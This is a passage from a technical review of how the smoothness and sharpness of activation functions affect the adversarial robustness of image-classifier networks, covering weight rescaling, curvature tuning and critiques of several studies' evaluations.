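Yu and colleagues explain the optimum through flat minima, which concern curvature with respect to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and squared loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight wᵢⱼ from input j to unit i is

(aᵢσ′(uᵢ)xⱼ)² + (f − y)aᵢσ″(uᵢ)xⱼ²,

where aᵢ is the unit's output weight. The corresponding diagonal entry of the input Hessian, from the formula in the previous section, is

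Σᵢ aᵢσ″(uᵢ)wᵢⱼ².

The second derivatives with respect to the weights and the input both contain σ″, but the first multiplies it by the squared input and the second by the squared weight. A network can therefore be nearly flat as a function of its weights and sharply curved as a function of its input, or the reverse.

They measured the root mean square of the weight derivatives over all parameters, and it was smallest for peaks between 4 and 10. This range closely matches the robustness curve, but the measurement used ordinarily trained networks, while the robustness figures come from adversarially trained ones. The formula also does not explain why ReLU would be worse than a sharp softplus, because ReLU's σ″ is zero at almost every input and the second term vanishes. A finite-scale version that counts the kinks crossed when the weights move might explain the difference.

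Flatness in the weights would not guarantee adversarial robustness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, proved that flatness limits how fast the loss can rise near the input where it is measured, but not further away. In their experiments, gradient attacks often moved images out of sharp regions into large flat ones where the network was confidently wrong. They also repeat a 2017 warning by Dinh and colleagues that sharpness computed from the raw Hessian can change if the same network is rewritten with different weights.

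### Rescaling can absorb sharpness

That warning applies to the activation as well. The softplus example in the previous section, where larger input weights made up for a gentler activation, works because softplus and Swish with sharpness β are both rescaled copies of their standard versions:

σ_β(u) = σ₁(βu)/β.

A unit with sharpness β, input weights w, bias b and output weight a therefore satisfies

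a·σ_β(w·x + b) = (a/β)·σ₁(βw·x + βb).

For example, a Swish unit with one input, β = 14, input weight w = 1 and output weight a = 1 computes the same function as a SiLU unit with input weight 14 and output weight 1/14. The largest second derivative with respect to x is 7 in both cases, since 0.5 × 14² / 14 = 7. A network can therefore represent the same set of functions at any sharpness.

Peak curvature can then matter only through training, where it can have an effect through initialisation or weight decay. If a unit's input typically lies between −1 and 1 at initialisation, the slope of SiLU rises gradually from about 0.07 to 0.93 over that range. Swish with β = 14 makes most of the same change between −0.2 and 0.2, so the network starts out much closer to a ReLU network. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which in the example is 2 for the sharp unit and about 196 for its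 SiLU equivalent, so it pushes the SiLU network away from sharp bends.

Most of these experiments use residual networks with batch normalisation, which makes the argument simple. Batch normalisation normalises a unit's input, then multiplies it by a trainable scale and adds a trainable shift. To turn a ResNet-18 with Swish at β = 14 into one with SiLU, one multiplies all these scales and shifts by 14 and divides the final layer's weights by 14, leaving the convolution weights unchanged.

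Gradient descent trains the two versions differently. The scales in the SiLU version are 14 times larger and their gradients 14 times smaller, so the same learning rate changes the function 14² = 196 times more slowly through them. In the final layer, it changes the function 196 times faster. Adjusting the starting values, learning rates and weight decay by the matching factors makes both networks compute the same function at every step of training, apart from rounding and a small constant inside batch normalisation. The optimum from 4 to 10 therefore applies to the usual starting scales and training settings, and should move if those change.

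Dai and colleagues have evidence that such choices can matter a lot. They trained networks with a ReLU whose slope for positive inputs is trainable. Rescaling the weights turns any such network into an ordinary ReLU network, so they attribute any difference in results to optimisation. On the WideResNet without extra images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.05% with the trainable slope and 51.95% with plain ReLU. With extra images, the two were within 0.2 points. The 6.9-point gap between these two ways of writing the same functions is larger than almost every gain attributed to smoothness in these studies.

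Rescaling the weights cannot offset every change to an activation function. It does not affect the ratio between leaky ReLU's two slopes, or the ratio of LiSHT's total change in slope to its steepest slope, so changing either ratio alters what a unit can compute.

### Changing the activation after training

Changing the sharpness of the activation after training changes the function itself, because the weights can no longer adapt. Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, replaced the ReLUs of ordinarily trained networks with the average of a Swish and a softplus and adjusted a single number that controls both. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, accuracy under l-infinity attack rose from 0.00% to 7.00% at a setting where the new activation has a peak second derivative of about 3. For ResNet-152, it rose from 0.30% to 13.53%. Under l2 attacks on ImageNet, no setting improved on ReLU for any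 of the three networks they tested.

There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. Hu and Balestriero used 1,000 images per dataset and chose the setting by its performance on test data. They kept ReLU wherever no other setting beat it, so the method could not appear to do harm. Their unmodified ResNet-18 kept 11.17% accuracy under l-infinity attack on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 0.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18 at 8/255, so Hu and Balestriero used a smaller perturbation budget or a weaker attack. Slight smoothing may have moved the decision boundary away from some images, or it may only have made adversarial perturbations harder for the attack to find. Testing each version of the network on perturbations computed for the other would help distinguish these explanations.

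Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, adversarially trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and ten other activations, seven of them smooth. Most alternatives beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both. They chose ReLU for a fixed learning rate and found another activation, TELU, to be a strong alternative when the rate fell during training. The rescaling argument gives a reason to expect the ranking to depend on the learning rate in this way.

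Dang and colleagues' test of robustness was weak, however. They attacked each image with FGSM at 8/255, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack budget, before classifying it. With the same learning-rate schedule, including this noise in training and testing raised the measured accuracy from 47.1% to 56.0%, but an attacker who expects the noise can allow for it. They also report 99.26% clean test accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, well above the usual 95% or so, which suggests an error in the evaluation.

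*dynActivation* (2026) tested a trainable version of Mish in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, accuracy fell by 64.8 points with this activation and by 69.3 with ReLU. That difference is small compared with what adversarial training achieves. A network that loses 64.8 points can keep at most 35.2% accuracy, whereas adversarially trained ResNet-18s keep around 50% at the larger budget of 8/255.

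### Flatter functions, better gradients or less overfitting

There are three possible explanations for the gains from smooth activations. The first is that the trained function is flatter around each image. Measurements of pointwise curvature do not support this. Singla and colleagues found larger eigenvalues of the input Hessian with more sharply curved activations, yet their Swish networks with sharper activations were more robust on test images. Curvature over a finite distance might still fall when a smooth activation helps, but none of these studies compares it across activations.

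Less overfitting explains why SiLU looks good at the end of a long training run, but not why a well-chosen sharpness helps. If it explained both, extra training images should have shrunk the advantage of a well-chosen sharpness, because they also reduce overfitting. Instead, with extra images, the lead of softplus with trained sharpness over ReLU grew from 0.8 to 3.1 points on ResNet-18 and from 0.8 to 1.7 on the WideResNet. SiLU on the WideResNet fell further behind ReLU, from 3.6 points to 4.2, which looks more like underfitting.

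The explanation with the most direct support is that smooth activations give better gradients during training, based on the experiment that changed only the backward pass. It would also fit the results on trainable slopes, where the functions are the same and only the optimisation differs. But Xie and colleagues ran the backward-pass experiment with a one-step attack, which misleading gradients harm most. With ten-step training on CIFAR-10, the gains from smoothness are often only about one point.

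A study to separate the three would first repeat the backward-pass experiment with a ten-step attack, several random seeds and AutoAttack. It would report the best and final checkpoints for each activation, with and without extra images, to distinguish the effect of overfitting. It could also test which part of training makes sharpness matter by starting a SiLU network with the batch-normalisation scales of its β = 14 equivalent, then adjusting the learning rates, then the weight decay, and checking after each change whether the network is as robust as the sharper one.

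The effect of flatness on robustness needs to be tested on networks that have finished training. One could train a network with softplus at β = 28 and then replace the activation with ReLU, which changes no unit's output by more than 0.025 for the same input. The pointwise curvature of the logits would drop to zero almost everywhere. If accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, the network's robustness did not come from its pointwise curvature. Measuring how much the gradient changes over steps between 1/255 and 8/255 in both networks would show whether they are equally flat at the scale of the attack.
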